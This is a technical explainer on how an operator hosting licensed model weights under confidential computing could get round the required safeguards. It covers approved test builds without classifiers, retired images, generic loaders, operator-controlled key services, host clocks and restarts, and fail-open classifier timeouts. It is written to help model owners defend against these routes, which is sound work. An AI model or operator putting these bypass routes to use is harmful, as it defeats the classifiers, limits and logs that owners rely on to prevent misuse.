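# How a hosting operator could bypass the safeguards required around licensed model weights

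## What the model owner requires and what the operator controls

A large language model's weights are the billions of numbers, set during training, that turn a prompt into a response. Anyone with a readable copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model for any purpose, so many developers of leading models keep the weights to themselves and sell access over the internet. A developer can instead license the weights to another organisation, which runs them on its own machines under a licence that requires certain controls to run alongside the model at all times. Confidential computing, a family of hardware features that hide a program's memory from the machine's administrators, might make such a licence enforceable.

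The model owner licenses the weights and sets the safeguards, which are the classifiers, usage limits and logging that must run around the model. These safeguards are separate from the refusals trained into the model itself. A safety classifier is a second model that screens prompts or responses and blocks those that are not allowed. The operator runs the machines and may be a cloud company or a large customer with a data centre. The end user sends prompts and reads responses. A key service between the owner and the operator holds the key to the encrypted weights and releases it only to a machine that has proved which software it is running.

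When a bank or ministry hosts a model in its own building, the users who might want unfiltered answers work for the same organisation as the operator's server administrators. A cloud company that hosts models for outside customers has less reason to interfere with the safeguards, but an intruder or dishonest employee there would have the same technical powers.

### Why an owner would license weights to a host it does not fully trust

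The reasons are mostly commercial. Google Cloud points to organisations that could not use the latest AI because regulation, sovereignty rules, delay or the volume of their data meant they had to keep it on their own premises. NVIDIA's reference architecture *Deploying Proprietary Models Securely with NVIDIA Confidential Computing on Self-Hosted Kubernetes* (2026) adds that customers want to depend less on metered access and to predict what heavy use will cost. An owner may also want its model on machines close to users so that responses arrive faster, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by Pattern Labs, an AI security company, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

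Without confidential computing, a model owner can keep its weights safe by serving the model from its own machines, but the customer then has to send its data offsite. Handing over readable weights lets the customer keep its data in-house but exposes the weights. NVIDIA presents confidential computing as a way to protect both.

That comparison leaves out safeguards, which change it. An owner that serves the model itself can put any safeguard it likes in front of the model, because it runs the whole service. Once the model moves to the operator's machines, the owner loses that control, and encrypting the weights does not by itself restore it. On its developer blog, NVIDIA names theft of the weights by the infrastructure owner as the biggest risk for model providers. For an owner worried about misuse, an operator that runs the model without its classifier is also a serious risk, even if it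 never steals anything.

### What the hardware can prove

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area whose memory the host's own administrators should not be able to read or alter. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list three properties: the host operating system's kernel cannot access the memory, debugging features are off, and the TEE can produce signed proof of the code it is running. A virtual machine that runs entirely inside a TEE is called a confidential virtual machine. Large models also need accelerators, chiefly graphics processors (GPUs), so the protection must extend to those chips. NVIDIA's H100 was the first GPU to support this, according to Biderman, Narayan and Ré in *Mind the Trust Gap*. The processor and the GPU encrypt the data they exchange.

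The proof rests on three things:

- A measurement is a cryptographic hash of the software, and sometimes the settings, loaded into a TEE. A hash works as a fingerprint: change one byte of the program and a different value comes out.
- An attestation is a hardware-signed statement of a TEE's measurements that a remote party can check. The signature comes from a key that the manufacturer builds into the chip.
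- Reference values are the list of measurements that the checking party accepts.

A matching hash confirms that the machine loaded exactly the program the owner examined, including anything the owner overlooked. Security therefore depends heavily on that examination. Pattern Labs and Anthropic ask that the parties be able to audit the source code and establish that the compiled program corresponds to it, since whoever controls the build could insert code that isn't in the source. The cleanest method is a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the source separately and compares the results. This takes engineering discipline, because every step, from compiler to final image, must produce identical output each time.

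### One deployment, from delivery to response

The sequence below takes the key-release design of Pattern Labs and Anthropic and adds the screening that a licence of this kind would demand.

1. The owner encrypts the weights and delivers them. The operator can keep the encrypted files on ordinary storage, since they are unreadable without the key.
2. The operator starts the TEE. A loader program on the host, which the operator owns and runs, launches the software image that both sides have agreed on, and the hardware measures it.
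3. The TEE attests. The software inside creates a short-lived pair of keys and places the public one in the attestation, which the hardware signs. On a GPU server the evidence covers the processor and the GPU together.
4. The key service checks the signature and compares the measurements with its reference values. If they match, it encrypts the weights' key with the public key from the attestation and sends it back. The reply crosses the operator's network, but only the software in the TEE can open it.
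5. The software decrypts the weights in protected memory and loads them onto the GPU.
6. An end user's prompt arrives. The safety classifier reads it and, if the prompt passes, the model produces a response.
7. The classifier screens the response before it leaves the TEE, and the software records the use against the licence's limits.

The steps up to the decryption of the weights follow published designs, but the screening does not. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe the program in the TEE as a generic loader that decrypts the weights, runs the model and does nothing with the weights beyond what inference needs. NVIDIA's introduction to the reference architecture goes straight from key release to inference and mentions no safety classifier. A program could meet every requirement in either description and still answer any prompt. The designs are meant to keep weights and data secret, so this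 is not a flaw in them. The hardware protects that secrecy and identifies the software, but whether the safeguards are enforced depends entirely on what that software does.

If the classifier runs on the operator's ordinary host, in front of the TEE, the operator can send prompts around it without changing the attestation. The remedy is to run the classifier in the same TEE as the model, or to have the software in the TEE refuse any prompt that lacks proof of screening. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) suggests a version of the second approach, in which the secure loader might one day require a signature from a safety classifier before it runs inference. Either design also needs a rule for what happens when the classifier is unavailable.

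Control of logging is harder to assign because the licence may require the owner to receive records of use, while the customer chose local hosting to keep its data to itself. NVIDIA resolves this conflict in the customer's favour. The model provider does not see inputs or outputs, and the enterprise that owns the data controls telemetry collection. An owner who wants logs as a safeguard therefore has to negotiate for them and build logging into the measured software. As a compromise, the owner might receive only counts and classifier decisions, but these would omit much of the detail needed to investigate misuse.

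The protected hardware slows large models only a little. Biderman and colleagues timed models on a confidential H100 and found that throughput fell by 22% for a model with 3 billion parameters and by 0.3% for one with 32 billion, averaged over several batch sizes. The slowdown was greater with very large batches, and attestation added two to six seconds at the start of each chat. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the vendor's own benchmark of its newer Blackwell chips, reports up to 98% of unprotected performance. Biderman and colleagues measured the model alone, so running a classifier on every prompt and response would add to the overhead they found.

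### What remains in the operator's hands

In the threat model of Pattern Labs and Anthropic, an attacker has complete control over every machine, network and storage resource outside the TEE. The operator of a licensed deployment has nearly this much control as part of its job. In the *Primary Roles* chapter of NVIDIA's reference architecture, the platform operator runs the hardware, firmware, GPU mode, networking, storage, monitoring and incident response, while the model provider manages or delegates the verifier, the reference values and the key release.

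| What the operator controls | What it can do | What may depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Host software | Launch, schedule, duplicate and stop virtual machines | Which image starts, and how many copies run |
| Network | Delay, block or redirect traffic to and from the TEE | Contact with the key service, an outside classifier or a log store |
| Storage | Withhold files or put back older versions | Usage totals and logs that must survive a restart |
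| Clock | Set the time that the host supplies to its virtual machines | Daily limits and the licence's expiry date |
| Restarts | Stop and start the TEE at will | Any count that the software keeps only in memory |
| Settings | Choose firmware, GPU mode and launch options | Whether the audited program behaves as it did in the audit |
| Physical access | Open, probe or modify the machine | The secrecy of the TEE itself |

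Most of these powers do not let the operator read the weights or change the program, but they can still weaken safeguards indirectly. For example, a limit of a thousand requests a day is easy to get around if the program takes the date from the host and loses its count at every restart. To prevent this, the program needs a time source and a counter that the operator cannot reset. That usually means contacting a server the owner trusts, which brings back the network dependence that local hosting was partly supposed to remove.

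Cohere's *Security Model*, which describes the Canadian model developer's encrypted hosting service, says that the infrastructure operator still controls scheduling and can stop or restart the environment. Designers of confidential systems generally accept this because a stopped server leaks nothing. Interruption can matter more to an owner with safeguards to enforce if it stops a classifier or a log store while the model keeps running. Whether the operator gains anything then depends on how the software handles the missing component.

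Cohere also says its design does not address physical probing or side channels, which leak information through timing, memory traffic, power or other physical effects of a computation. An operator is unusually well placed to exploit both, because the machine is in its building and it can get to the machine without anyone noticing. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats resistance to physical tampering by well-resourced attackers as an open research challenge. A licence can add inspections, seals and cameras, which make an attack harder but bring back some of the trust in people that the hardware was meant to replace.

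How much this should worry an owner depends on the operator. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) classifies twenty ways to govern AI systems while they run. He distinguishes a model's deployer from its developer and users, and considers a deployer that subverts attestation or lies about which model it is serving. He rates none of the twenty mechanisms adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state. The same hardware is a much more serious obstacle for a company with an ordinary IT department and a reputation to protect.

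### Three conditions for the safeguards to hold

For the safeguards to apply to every use of licensed weights, three things must be true together:

1. Only approved software receives the key.
2. Every path by which an output can leave that software passes through the safeguards.
3. Both of these stay true for as long as the weights are in memory.

Control of the key depends on the key service and its list of reference values. A strict attestation check does not protect the key if the operator can edit the rule for accepting measurements, or if the list still includes an old version with a known flaw.

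Standard confidential computing does least to meet the requirement about output paths. A production inference server usually has several, since it may stream responses word by word, process batches overnight, write error reports, and offer administrators a test interface. Any output path that skips the classifier is a gap, and the attestation will still be valid because the owner approved the program that contains it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic already ask the model owner to audit the path that the weights take through the software, to be sure that nothing copies them out. An owner with safeguards to enforce also has to trace the path of the responses. The remedy is a small program with a single output path that passes through the classifier. This reduces flexibility, since each new feature then needs another audit and a new reference value.

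NVIDIA describes the attestation handshake as typically a one-time event at startup, after which it adds no delay to individual requests. The key service may therefore have last checked the machine months before a given prompt arrives. If the software can load a new setting or component after that check, the original measurement will not reflect the change. An owner can fix the relevant settings inside the measured image, require fresh attestation at intervals, or use hardware to restrict what the running software may load. Even with repeated attestation, once the software has the key and has decrypted the weights, a later refusal by the key service does not remove them from memory, so the software must be written to erase them or stop running when refused.

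These three conditions are effective only if the TEE contains the only readable copy of the weights within the operator's reach. Anyone who obtains a plaintext copy from elsewhere can run the model on other hardware with no classifier, limits or log, and can also retrain it. Ansari notes that fine-tuning removes the safeguards inside a model, while controls on the surrounding platform can survive it, but a thief running a private copy avoids those controls too. A leak can also start with the owner. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that the weights normally exist unencrypted on the owner's side before it prepares them for delivery, and that an insecure backup can defeat the whole scheme.

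Even with all three conditions in place, a user may phrase a harmful request so that a working classifier lets it through. An owner also faces this classifier weakness on its own servers.

### How far such deployments exist in late 2026

Confidential computing for language models is in commercial use, but much of it protects users' prompts from the service. The largest example in the opening survey of the paper *OpenPcc* (2026) is Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles server-side requests for Apple Intelligence. Apple both runs the service and makes the chips that attest to it, so the system is meant to reassure users, and there is no outside host for a model owner to guard against. Google's Private AI Compute has a similar aim. Cohere's encrypted service likewise keeps prompts and responses from the cloud provider and from Cohere itself. These systems show that attested inference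 works in production, but they are weak evidence that anyone can enforce a licence against a host.

The label "confidential" also gives little information about whom a system excludes. Biderman and colleagues set out to avoid trusting the cloud provider, but concede that their demonstration required trust in Microsoft's Azure because it ran on closed virtual-machine code they could not inspect.

Ansari's taxonomy, dated 10 September 2026, states that "Anthropic and OpenAI do not document confidential inference." This is too strong for Anthropic, which in June 2025 published both the white paper with Pattern Labs and its own post describing a trusted loader, a key server and a system that its engineers were working on. But Ansari was asking whether vendors offer customers attested inference through their programming interfaces, and he relied on snapshots of vendor documentation from 22 May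 2026. The statement fits that narrower question, since Anthropic called its work early and declined to forecast what features might come of it. *OpenPcc* similarly describes the white paper as a high-level overview without a deployable implementation. The claim about OpenAI rests on Ansari's snapshots.

In its 2025 design, Anthropic planned to rely on its compute providers for physical security and for the hypervisor, the software that separates virtual machines from one another, because the features needed to share encrypted memory with accelerators were not yet well established. An owner who relies on the operator in this way still trusts it with two of the most important powers in the table above.

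Systems that protect weights from the host have appeared mostly on customers' own premises, outside the interfaces that Ansari surveyed. IT-Online's *Nvidid, Google Cloud partner on agentic and physical AI* (2026) reported in April that Google's Gemini models were in preview on Google Distributed Cloud, which runs in customers' data centres, with prompts and fine-tuning data hidden from infrastructure operators. Those measures protect the customer, but Dell, which supplies servers for the product, writes that the models also stay encrypted from system memory through to GPU memory. The Paypers' *NVIDIA teams up with Google Cloud to bring AI reasoning to businesses* also mentions protection for model owners against unauthorised access and tampering. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes two more cases in which proprietary weights stay encrypted on customers' premises. One involves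 Dell and SpaceXAI, the developer of the Grok models, and the other involves the speech company Deepgram and the security firm Fortanix. These accounts come from vendors, partners and the trade press, and NVIDIA's short descriptions of the two cases cover the secrecy of weights and data but don't mention usage controls.

On 21 October 2026 NVIDIA launched the newest variant, Confidential Bare Metal, which lets developers of frontier models run sensitive work on dedicated servers belonging to cloud companies and enterprises, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). "Bare metal" means that one customer has the whole physical machine, without the provider's virtualisation layer underneath. NVIDIA says the model owner operates and verifies this environment itself. The operator would then lose control of the host software and most of the settings, keeping only the building,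 the power supply, the network connection and the physical machine. The owner would have to run servers in someone else's data centre, and customers who wanted to administer their own AI systems would no longer be able to.

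## The key service and the list of approved software

A TEE's hardware reports which software the machine has loaded, but a separate component must decide whether that software may decrypt the weights. In Anthropic's design, the key server ultimately makes that decision. An operator who can influence it does not need to defeat the hardware. The operator can start a program of its choice and, if that program is on the approved list, receive the key as usual.

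### How the key reaches the TEE

The usual arrangement, called envelope encryption, uses two keys. A data key encrypts the weights, and a wrapping key, which stays inside the key service, encrypts the data key. The operator can store the encrypted data key beside the encrypted weights, since neither is usable without the wrapping key. The key service therefore never has to handle the weights, which are very large, and the owner can give each customer's copy its own data key.

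Write W for the weights, D for the data key and K for the wrapping key, and let E_D(W) mean "W encrypted with D". The operator then stores E_D(W) and E_K(D). In the reference design of Pattern Labs and Anthropic, release works like this:

1. The software in the TEE opens an encrypted connection to the key service through relay programs on the host, which are its only way out.
2. It sends E_K(D) and its attestation, which contains the measurements and a one-time public key P.
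3. The key service checks the attestation. If it passes, the service uses K to recover D and returns E_P(D).
4. The software recovers D with the private key that matches P, and then decrypts the weights.

One signature covers both the measurements and P, so the operator cannot replace P with its own public key while relaying the messages. If P were sent unsigned, the owner would still have good evidence about the software but could not tell who could read the reply.

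A published example of the checks in step 3 comes from Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper on the service that runs AI features over WhatsApp messages inside TEEs. There the verifier is the user's phone, but a key service needs much the same list:

- The signature leads back to a root key of the chip's manufacturer that the verifier already holds.
- The public key in the attestation matches the one in use on the connection.
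- The attestation contains a random value that the verifier chose for this connection, which gives freshness.
- The firmware is recent enough and the platform settings are acceptable, with debug mode off.
- The measurements belong to approved software whose approval is still in force.

An attacker who could forge the hardware's signature would pass all of these checks, and a key service that validated signatures incorrectly would accept a substituted image.

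Some designs have the end user verify the TEE too. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes experimental work with the Tinfoil project in which the model provider checks the TEE before releasing the key to an encrypted container image, and the user checks that the TEE runs the approved model and inference code. The user's check protects the user's data, but it does little to help an owner enforce safeguards, because a user who wants unfiltered answers has no reason to complain that the classifier is missing. In a licensed deployment, the owner may therefore have to rely on the key service alone to reject a TEE that lacks the safeguards.

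Pattern Labs and Anthropic observe that with a key service, reading the weights requires permission under a policy rather than knowledge of a key. They recommend logging every use of the service to decrypt weights, and for especially risky models they suggest keeping the service offline except when a TEE needs the key. Under a licence, the owner could also use that log to see how many copies of the model the operator had started. The drawback of keeping the service offline is that a crashed server would have to wait for someone to reconnect the service.

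### Where the key service runs

Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic compare three places to run the key service. In each, a different group of people can change the release policy.

The most convenient place to keep the key is the cloud provider's own key-management service, in an account that belongs to the model owner, at the same provider that hosts the inference. Some of these services already support policies that release a key only to an attested TEE, so the owner has little to build. But the owner's cloud administrators can edit the policy, and so can an intruder who takes over one of their accounts. In the white paper's example, an intruder with a compromised administrator account at Amazon Web Services could gain permission to decrypt through a single policy change. The provider also has network and physical access to the service. If the provider is also the operator under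 the licence, the key is held by the party the owner meant to keep it from.

That objection is weaker when a bank or a ministry hosts the model in its own building and the model's owner keeps the key with an unrelated cloud company. The host then has no administrative access to the key service, but the owner has to trust the cloud company instead.

An owner can also write its own key service and run it on its own machine. This takes the policy out of the host's cloud, but the owner's staff can still change it, and so could anyone who stole their credentials. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore seem to overstate the benefit when they say this eliminates the risk that an attacker edits the policy. Requiring two people to approve each change would reduce the risk. Building the service takes considerable work, since the owner has to protect the keys, secure a connection across an outside network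 and write code that validates attestations correctly. The white paper describes both the key protection and the validation as potentially challenging engineering. The operator also depends on the owner's server at each start.

Running the key service inside the inference TEE avoids the outside connection, and the key never leaves protected memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's report on securing model weights as effectively requiring this option at its two highest security levels, which are meant to withstand attempted theft by attackers up to and including the most capable states. If the release rules are part of the measured program, any change to them produces a different image with a different measurement. This option is even harder to engineer. Some confidential virtual machines have no persistent storage for a key, so the TEE may have to run permanently and hold the key in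 its encrypted memory. If the operator then restarted the machine, the key would be destroyed and the owner would have to deliver the weights again.

Another drawback of the in-TEE service, for a licence with safeguards, is that no outside service can refuse further requests once the weights are in the TEE. The owner must still check the TEE before the weights go in, but if it later finds a fault in its classifier, it would have to rely on software already at the operator's site to respond. This placement best protects the secrecy of the weights, but it may also give the owner the least power to change its decision later.

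Anthropic is also exploring independent key servers, run by other parties that validate the trusted code themselves. This might suit a licence because the customer also has reason to distrust the owner. An owner with sole control of the list could approve an image that copies out the customer's prompts. If an independent party had to agree to every addition, neither side could change the software alone, but urgent fixes would also need that party's approval.

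### When the operator administers the key service

Suppose a bank insists on running the key service on its own servers so that the model can start when its outside connection is down. The bank already stores the encrypted weights. Its administrators can now add a measurement to the list, and the service will release the key to a program the model owner has never seen. They may not even need to, since someone with full control of an ordinary server can often read the secrets it holds. Neither method requires breaking the hardware or forging an attestation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that the assurance fails whenever anyone other than the model owner controls the key service and only software policies protect it.

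NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, a chapter of its reference architectures for proprietary models, deals with this by separating roles. A "key-release authority" owns the reference values, the verifier's policy and the key system's configuration, and by default has no administrative rights over hosts or virtual machines. NVIDIA lists a compromised attestation or key-release administrator among the threats the design does not protect against, so the parties have to establish the separation themselves.

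An ordinary configuration choice can remove the separation between the key broker and the operator. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* has the parties record whether the key broker runs inside the same cluster as the model or outside it, and leaves the operator to configure an external key-management system. A broker inside the cluster is safe only if the cluster's administrators cannot alter its policy or read its keys, and under a licence those administrators usually work for the operator.

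If the service has to be on the operator's premises, the owner can run it in a separate TEE and send it the wrapping key only after checking that TEE's attestation. The reference values can go into the measured image, but then each change to the list requires a new release of the key service. A separate file signed by the owner is easier to update, but the service then needs a version counter that the operator cannot reset, or the operator could put back an older signed list. A hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that stores keys, would make the wrapping key hard to copy, but it would not help if the operator sets the policy under which the module releases data keys.

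### What a reference value actually approves

A measurement identifies what the hardware hashed, but not what the software loads afterwards. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a generic loader that can serve many models and seldom needs to change. An owner that approves only this loader has approved every configuration it can run, including one without a classifier.

Anthropic's version narrows this somewhat, because its loader runs only programs that the company's secure build server has signed after review by several engineers. The approved set is therefore every signed program the loader still accepts. If the server once signed a build without a classifier, perhaps for a speed test, the loader would accept that build too unless another rule excluded it.

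The key service can make the classifier a condition of releasing the key only if the approved measurement covers the classifier's program, its weights, and the code that calls it. The same program with different weights might let every prompt through, and an image could contain a working classifier that no code calls.

The outcome depends on what is on the list. Suppose an owner has two builds of the same inference service. Build A contains the model server, the classifier with its weights, and code that sends every prompt and response through the classifier. Build B contains only the model server. The owner's engineers made Build B to measure speed on the operator's hardware and added its measurement to the reference values so that their tests would run. The complete image of Build A has the measurement 7c41…, and the complete image of Build B has the measurement e09b….

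| What the owner approves | Operator starts A | Operator starts B |
|---|---|---|
| 7c41… and e09b… | Key service releases the key; classifier runs | Key service releases the key; no classifier |
| 7c41… only | Key service releases the key; classifier runs | Key service refuses |
| Only a generic loader, which fetches A or B after startup | Key service releases the key; classifier runs | Key service releases the key; no classifier |

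When both measurements are on the list, the operator can choose B at any time without failing a check. A more careful audit of A would not prevent this. With the generic loader, the key service cannot tell A from B, because the hardware measures the same loader each time.

The simplest remedy is to remove B from the list. An owner that needs B can encrypt a test copy of the weights with a separate data key and let B open only that copy. The owner should also restrict the test key to particular chips, because the measurements identify the software but not the company running it. Meta does something similar for WhatsApp by publishing the identities of its authorised hosts in an outside log.

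Putting the classifier inside the measured image is the simplest way to cover all three parts, but every improvement to the classifier then requires a new image and a new reference value. NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* describes the same consequence for a whole virtual machine. Any change to the inference server, the drivers or policy-relevant configuration alters the measurements, and someone has to approve the new measurements before production keys become available again.

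A manifest, which lists software packages and their expected hashes, can make updates easier. In Meta's system, the measured base image contains a manifest and a loader that checks each package against it. Meta also records models and system prompts separately from the programs, and a connecting client's policy specifies which kinds of component must appear in the evidence. An owner could use the same structure and configure its key service to require proof of an approved classifier before releasing the key.

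The hashes in such a manifest must cover the files' arrangement as well as their contents. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), a security review by the consultancy Trail of Bits, found that Meta's hashes for private components such as models left out file names and folder structure. Rearranged files could therefore match an approved hash while playing a different role. The reviewers rated this low in severity and recommended hashing each folder as a single archive. Meta had not made the change when they checked its fixes, and replied that private components cannot contain unmeasured code and that internal review limits the risk. That reply would be less reassuring for a classifier, because swapping one data file for another could change which prompts pass without any new code.

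### Old versions that can still obtain the key

Every approved release adds an entry to the reference values, and the entry stays there until someone removes it. If the owner finds a flaw in release 5 and ships release 6, the operator may still have the release 5 image on disk. The hardware will measure that image correctly, and the key service will send it the key if release 5 is still listed. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker could use a retired, vulnerable image to run their own code with access to the decrypted weights. They recommend removing an image's access to decryption when the owner retires it, with particular care if the owner retired it because of a security flaw.

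For an owner that requires safeguards, a release can be vulnerable even without a security flaw, because it may contain an older classifier that missed a category of harmful request. If that release stays on the list, an operator can go back to the weaker classifier. The owner should therefore withdraw old reference values after a classifier update, as it would after a security patch.

Hess and colleagues found a version of this problem when they reviewed WhatsApp's system. Clients did not check the age of the proof that Meta had published an image, so an old image with a known flaw would still have passed. The reviewers classed the finding as informational and suggested a minimum version number in each client and, in the longer term, proofs that last only 24 hours. Meta introduced fixed expiry periods, set at three weeks for virtual-machine images. The reviewers accepted the fix but noted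 that shorter periods would be stronger.

According to the October 2026 version of Meta's white paper, the periods fit the company's release schedule. The base image changes weekly and expires within weeks, while models change irregularly and last for months. To withdraw an image sooner, Meta publishes a revocation list every three hours, and each list's signature expires after 24 hours. A host could withhold new lists and keep presenting the last one until its signature expired, so a withdrawal might take up to about a day to reach every client. The expiry check also needs a clock that the host cannot set, so Meta combines a protected timer in the AMD processor with an authenticated time reading taken when the machine starts.

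WhatsApp's arrangement quickly cuts expired servers off from users because the phone checks the server on every new connection. A key service may check a licensed deployment only when the deployment starts, so removing a reference value blocks the next start but doesn't stop copies that are already running.

One way to reach running services is a lease, which requires the software to renew its permission with the key service at fixed intervals and erase the weights if renewal is refused. With a 24-hour lease, a withdrawal takes effect within a day, but a key service failure lasting more than a day would shut down a customer that had done nothing wrong. A lease also works only if the running release enforces it. It should work well for a release that is merely out of date, but if the flaw lets someone alter the program while it runs, they could presumably disable the lease too.

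Once a release is removed from the list, a server that was running it cannot restart after a crash until the operator installs the new image. The operator also cannot go back to the old release if the new one has problems. Owners will therefore be tempted to leave two or three releases approved at once. That seems reasonable for routine updates if each entry has an end date, but if an older release has a known hole in its safeguards, the operator could still run it and exploit the hole.

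Withdrawing a flawed release also cannot recover a key that has already leaked. Someone who used the release to copy the data key can decrypt the stored weights at any later time, even if the wrapping key is changed. Giving each new model version a fresh data key would limit the loss to the versions that the flawed release could open. For a similar reason, Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend against protecting too many copies with one key.

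### Whether the program matches its source

Everything so far assumes that the owner knows what is inside the image it approves. Reading the source code is not enough to know this, because whoever builds the image can change what goes into it. The owner cannot be sure that an operator who builds the image left the classifier in place, and if the owner builds it instead, the customer cannot be sure that the program keeps the customer's data private.

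A reproducible build removes that doubt. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the parties often must repeat three stages: compiling the program, assembling the container image, and packaging or signing that image for the TEE. A timestamp added during packaging would make the results differ. The white paper names Bazel as one build system that supports reproducible builds.

Where the parties cannot reproduce the build, they can use binary-analysis tools to compare the finished program with the source. This is likely to take more expert time and give less certainty, because an analyst has to judge whether each difference is harmless. The parties could also adopt an image from an open-source project or outside company that publishes its own evidence, but they would need to establish that the evidence is sound. For all these methods, the white paper advises keeping outside components to a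 minimum and vetting the compilers and other build tools.

NVIDIA asks for less by default. Its *Trust & Threat Model* says the parties can usually agree on signed components, measured builds, logging rules and a key-release policy instead of giving each other unrestricted access to their source code. It reserves source review, outside audits and reproducible-build evidence for high-assurance deployments, especially where code handles customers' data. The same chapter gives the model provider control of the image's contents. The operator then cannot remove the classifier during the build, and reproducibility mainly reassures the customer. The provider's own build servers are still a risk, because a dishonest engineer or an intruder could alter an image that colleagues then approve in good faith.

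Hess and colleagues found this internal weakness at Meta too. Their high-severity finding TOB-WAPI-18 was that nobody outside Meta could rebuild WhatsApp's images from public source code. Meta had neither reproducible builds nor a verifiable inventory of components. Someone had compiled the bootloader by hand, and the deployment process fetched it from internal storage. They noted that changing a single instruction in one program could be enough to plant a backdoor. They believed that one Meta engineer could have introduced malicious code that even Meta's own security staff would probably never find.

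The reviewers recommended building every component automatically from recorded source code. They also recommended that, before Meta published a new measurement, one engineer answer for the change and another, from a separate team, confirm that the automated build had produced the measurement. Meta responded with automated build pipelines that verify where each program came from. It also introduced manifests of outside components and based one of its images on the open-source inference program vLLM. The reviewers marked the finding as partially resolved because the images were still not fully reproducible and outsiders could not gain full assurance from the source code alone. In April 2026, Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) still described full reproducibility as challenging.

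Part of this finding applies less to a private licence. WhatsApp promises that independent researchers can examine the system, whereas an owner and an operator can show each other source code under a confidentiality agreement and rebuild the image together. The risk from a single engineer is just as great under a private licence, and reproducible builds are just as difficult. Meta only partly achieved them while preparing for a public launch, even with its resources and outside reviewers, so a smaller model owner should probably expect them to take sustained work.

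A model owner also needs assurance earlier than WhatsApp's users do. The review judged WhatsApp by a standard of "eventual transparency", which allows malicious code to be present as long as someone is likely to discover it eventually. An owner that learns months later that an approved image skipped the classifier can withdraw the reference value, but cannot take back the responses users have already received. It therefore makes sense to finish the independent rebuild before adding the measurement to the list. NVIDIA's configuration template already requires the parties to register an image's hash as a reference value before the key service releases production keys, and the owner could make a matching rebuild a condition of registration.

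## What happens when the safety classifier does not run

An approved image can contain a working classifier and match its source code exactly, yet still answer prompts that the classifier has not checked. This would happen because of the few lines of code that run when the classifier fails to reply. A fail-open program lets a request through when a check cannot run, and a fail-closed program refuses it. The two behave identically while the classifier is working, so everyday use does not reveal which kind is deployed. The attestation is valid for both.

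Teams often make this choice without noticing. *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too* (2026), a tianpan.co blog post about guardrails (checks placed around a model), traces it to error-handling code. If a handler logs the problem and carries on, the system fails open, even if the programmer only meant to prevent a crash. The post claims that almost no team knows whether its system fails open or closed, but this is one practitioner's impression. An owner who audits an image should still read the error handling as closely as the normal path.

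### A timeout, an overload and a lost connection

Suppose the program in the TEE sends each prompt to a classifier on another server and waits up to two seconds for a verdict. If a very long prompt takes the classifier 2.4 seconds, a fail-open program sends the prompt to the model after two seconds without a verdict. When the verdict arrives 0.4 seconds later, "block" has no effect unless the program has code to cancel the response. A fail-closed program returns an error after two seconds, and the user can try again.

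An overload causes many of these timeouts at once. If the classifier can check 100 prompts a second and 150 arrive, the queue grows by 50 a second. After four seconds it holds 200 prompts, and a new one waits two seconds, which is the timeout limit. If the program removes expired prompts from the queue, the classifier still checks about two-thirds of the traffic, and under fail-open the other third goes through unchecked. If expired prompts stay in the queue, the classifier checks prompts that have already gone to the model, and almost everything new goes through unchecked. According to tianpan.co, teams tend to give guardrails only a fraction of the main model's capacity, so in a traffic spike the classifier reaches its limit before the model does.

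When the connection to the classifier drops altogether, every prompt goes through under fail-open until the link returns, and none does under fail-closed.

All three failures can also happen after the model has answered, when the program requests a check on the response. A fail-closed program then has to discard text the model has already generated, which wastes the computation and gives engineers a reason to prefer fail-open for output checks.

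### What existing products do by default

Azure OpenAI, the cloud service through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models, is designed to fail open. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* explains that if the filter is down or cannot finish in time, the request completes without filtering. The reply has status code 200, the standard web code for success, and contains the model's text and an error object with the message "The contents are not filtered". Microsoft advises developers to check for that object. It also monitors for abuse separately from the filter, so it might still notice an unfiltered response later.

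The error object only helps if the person who receives it wants filtering. A company building a children's tutoring app would act on it. But in a licensed deployment, the recipient may be a user who wanted an unfiltered answer, and the model owner would not see the reply.

Many companies send their model traffic through a gateway, a program that stands in front of one or more models and applies checks, often by calling a separate moderation service. Some gateways block traffic by default when a check fails to run. MuleSoft's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails Policy*, LangWatch's *Guardrails* and the AISIX gateway's *Guardrail Behavior* each describe such a product.

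Other vendors put uptime first. Cisco's *Fail modes*, which covers a tool that inspects coding agents' actions, argues that disabling a developer's tool because a helper process restarted is worse than a brief gap in inspection. TrueFoundry's *AI Gateway Guardrails Overview* recommends a setting that blocks violations but lets traffic through on errors, and calls it the "safest default". Mend, which publishes a guardrail library, uses "fail-safe" for a mode in which a failed check does not stop the request. TrueFoundry and Mend both use "safe" to mean that the application keeps running, so an owner negotiating a licence should ask for the specific behaviour they want when a check fails, rather than for a "safe" mode.

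Defaults can differ within a single product. The LiteLLM gateway supports many outside classifiers through plug-ins. When the classifier fails, the plug-in described in LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail* lets requests through by default, while the one described in its *Vigil Guard* and the plug-in for PromptGuard refuse them.

| Product | Default when the check cannot run | Exception or condition |
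|---|---|---|
| MuleSoft | Refuses after 5 seconds | Streamed responses pass unscreened |
| LangWatch | Refuses after 5 seconds | Checks on streamed chunks always fail open, after 50 milliseconds |
| AISIX, in *Guardrail Behavior* | Refuses, since version 0.11.0 | File uploads and downloads are never screened |
| LiteLLM with Vigil Guard | Refuses | The check is off unless a caller or a setting turns it on |
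| LiteLLM with Cygnal | Lets through after 30 seconds | An unusable score counts as a failed check, so it also goes through |
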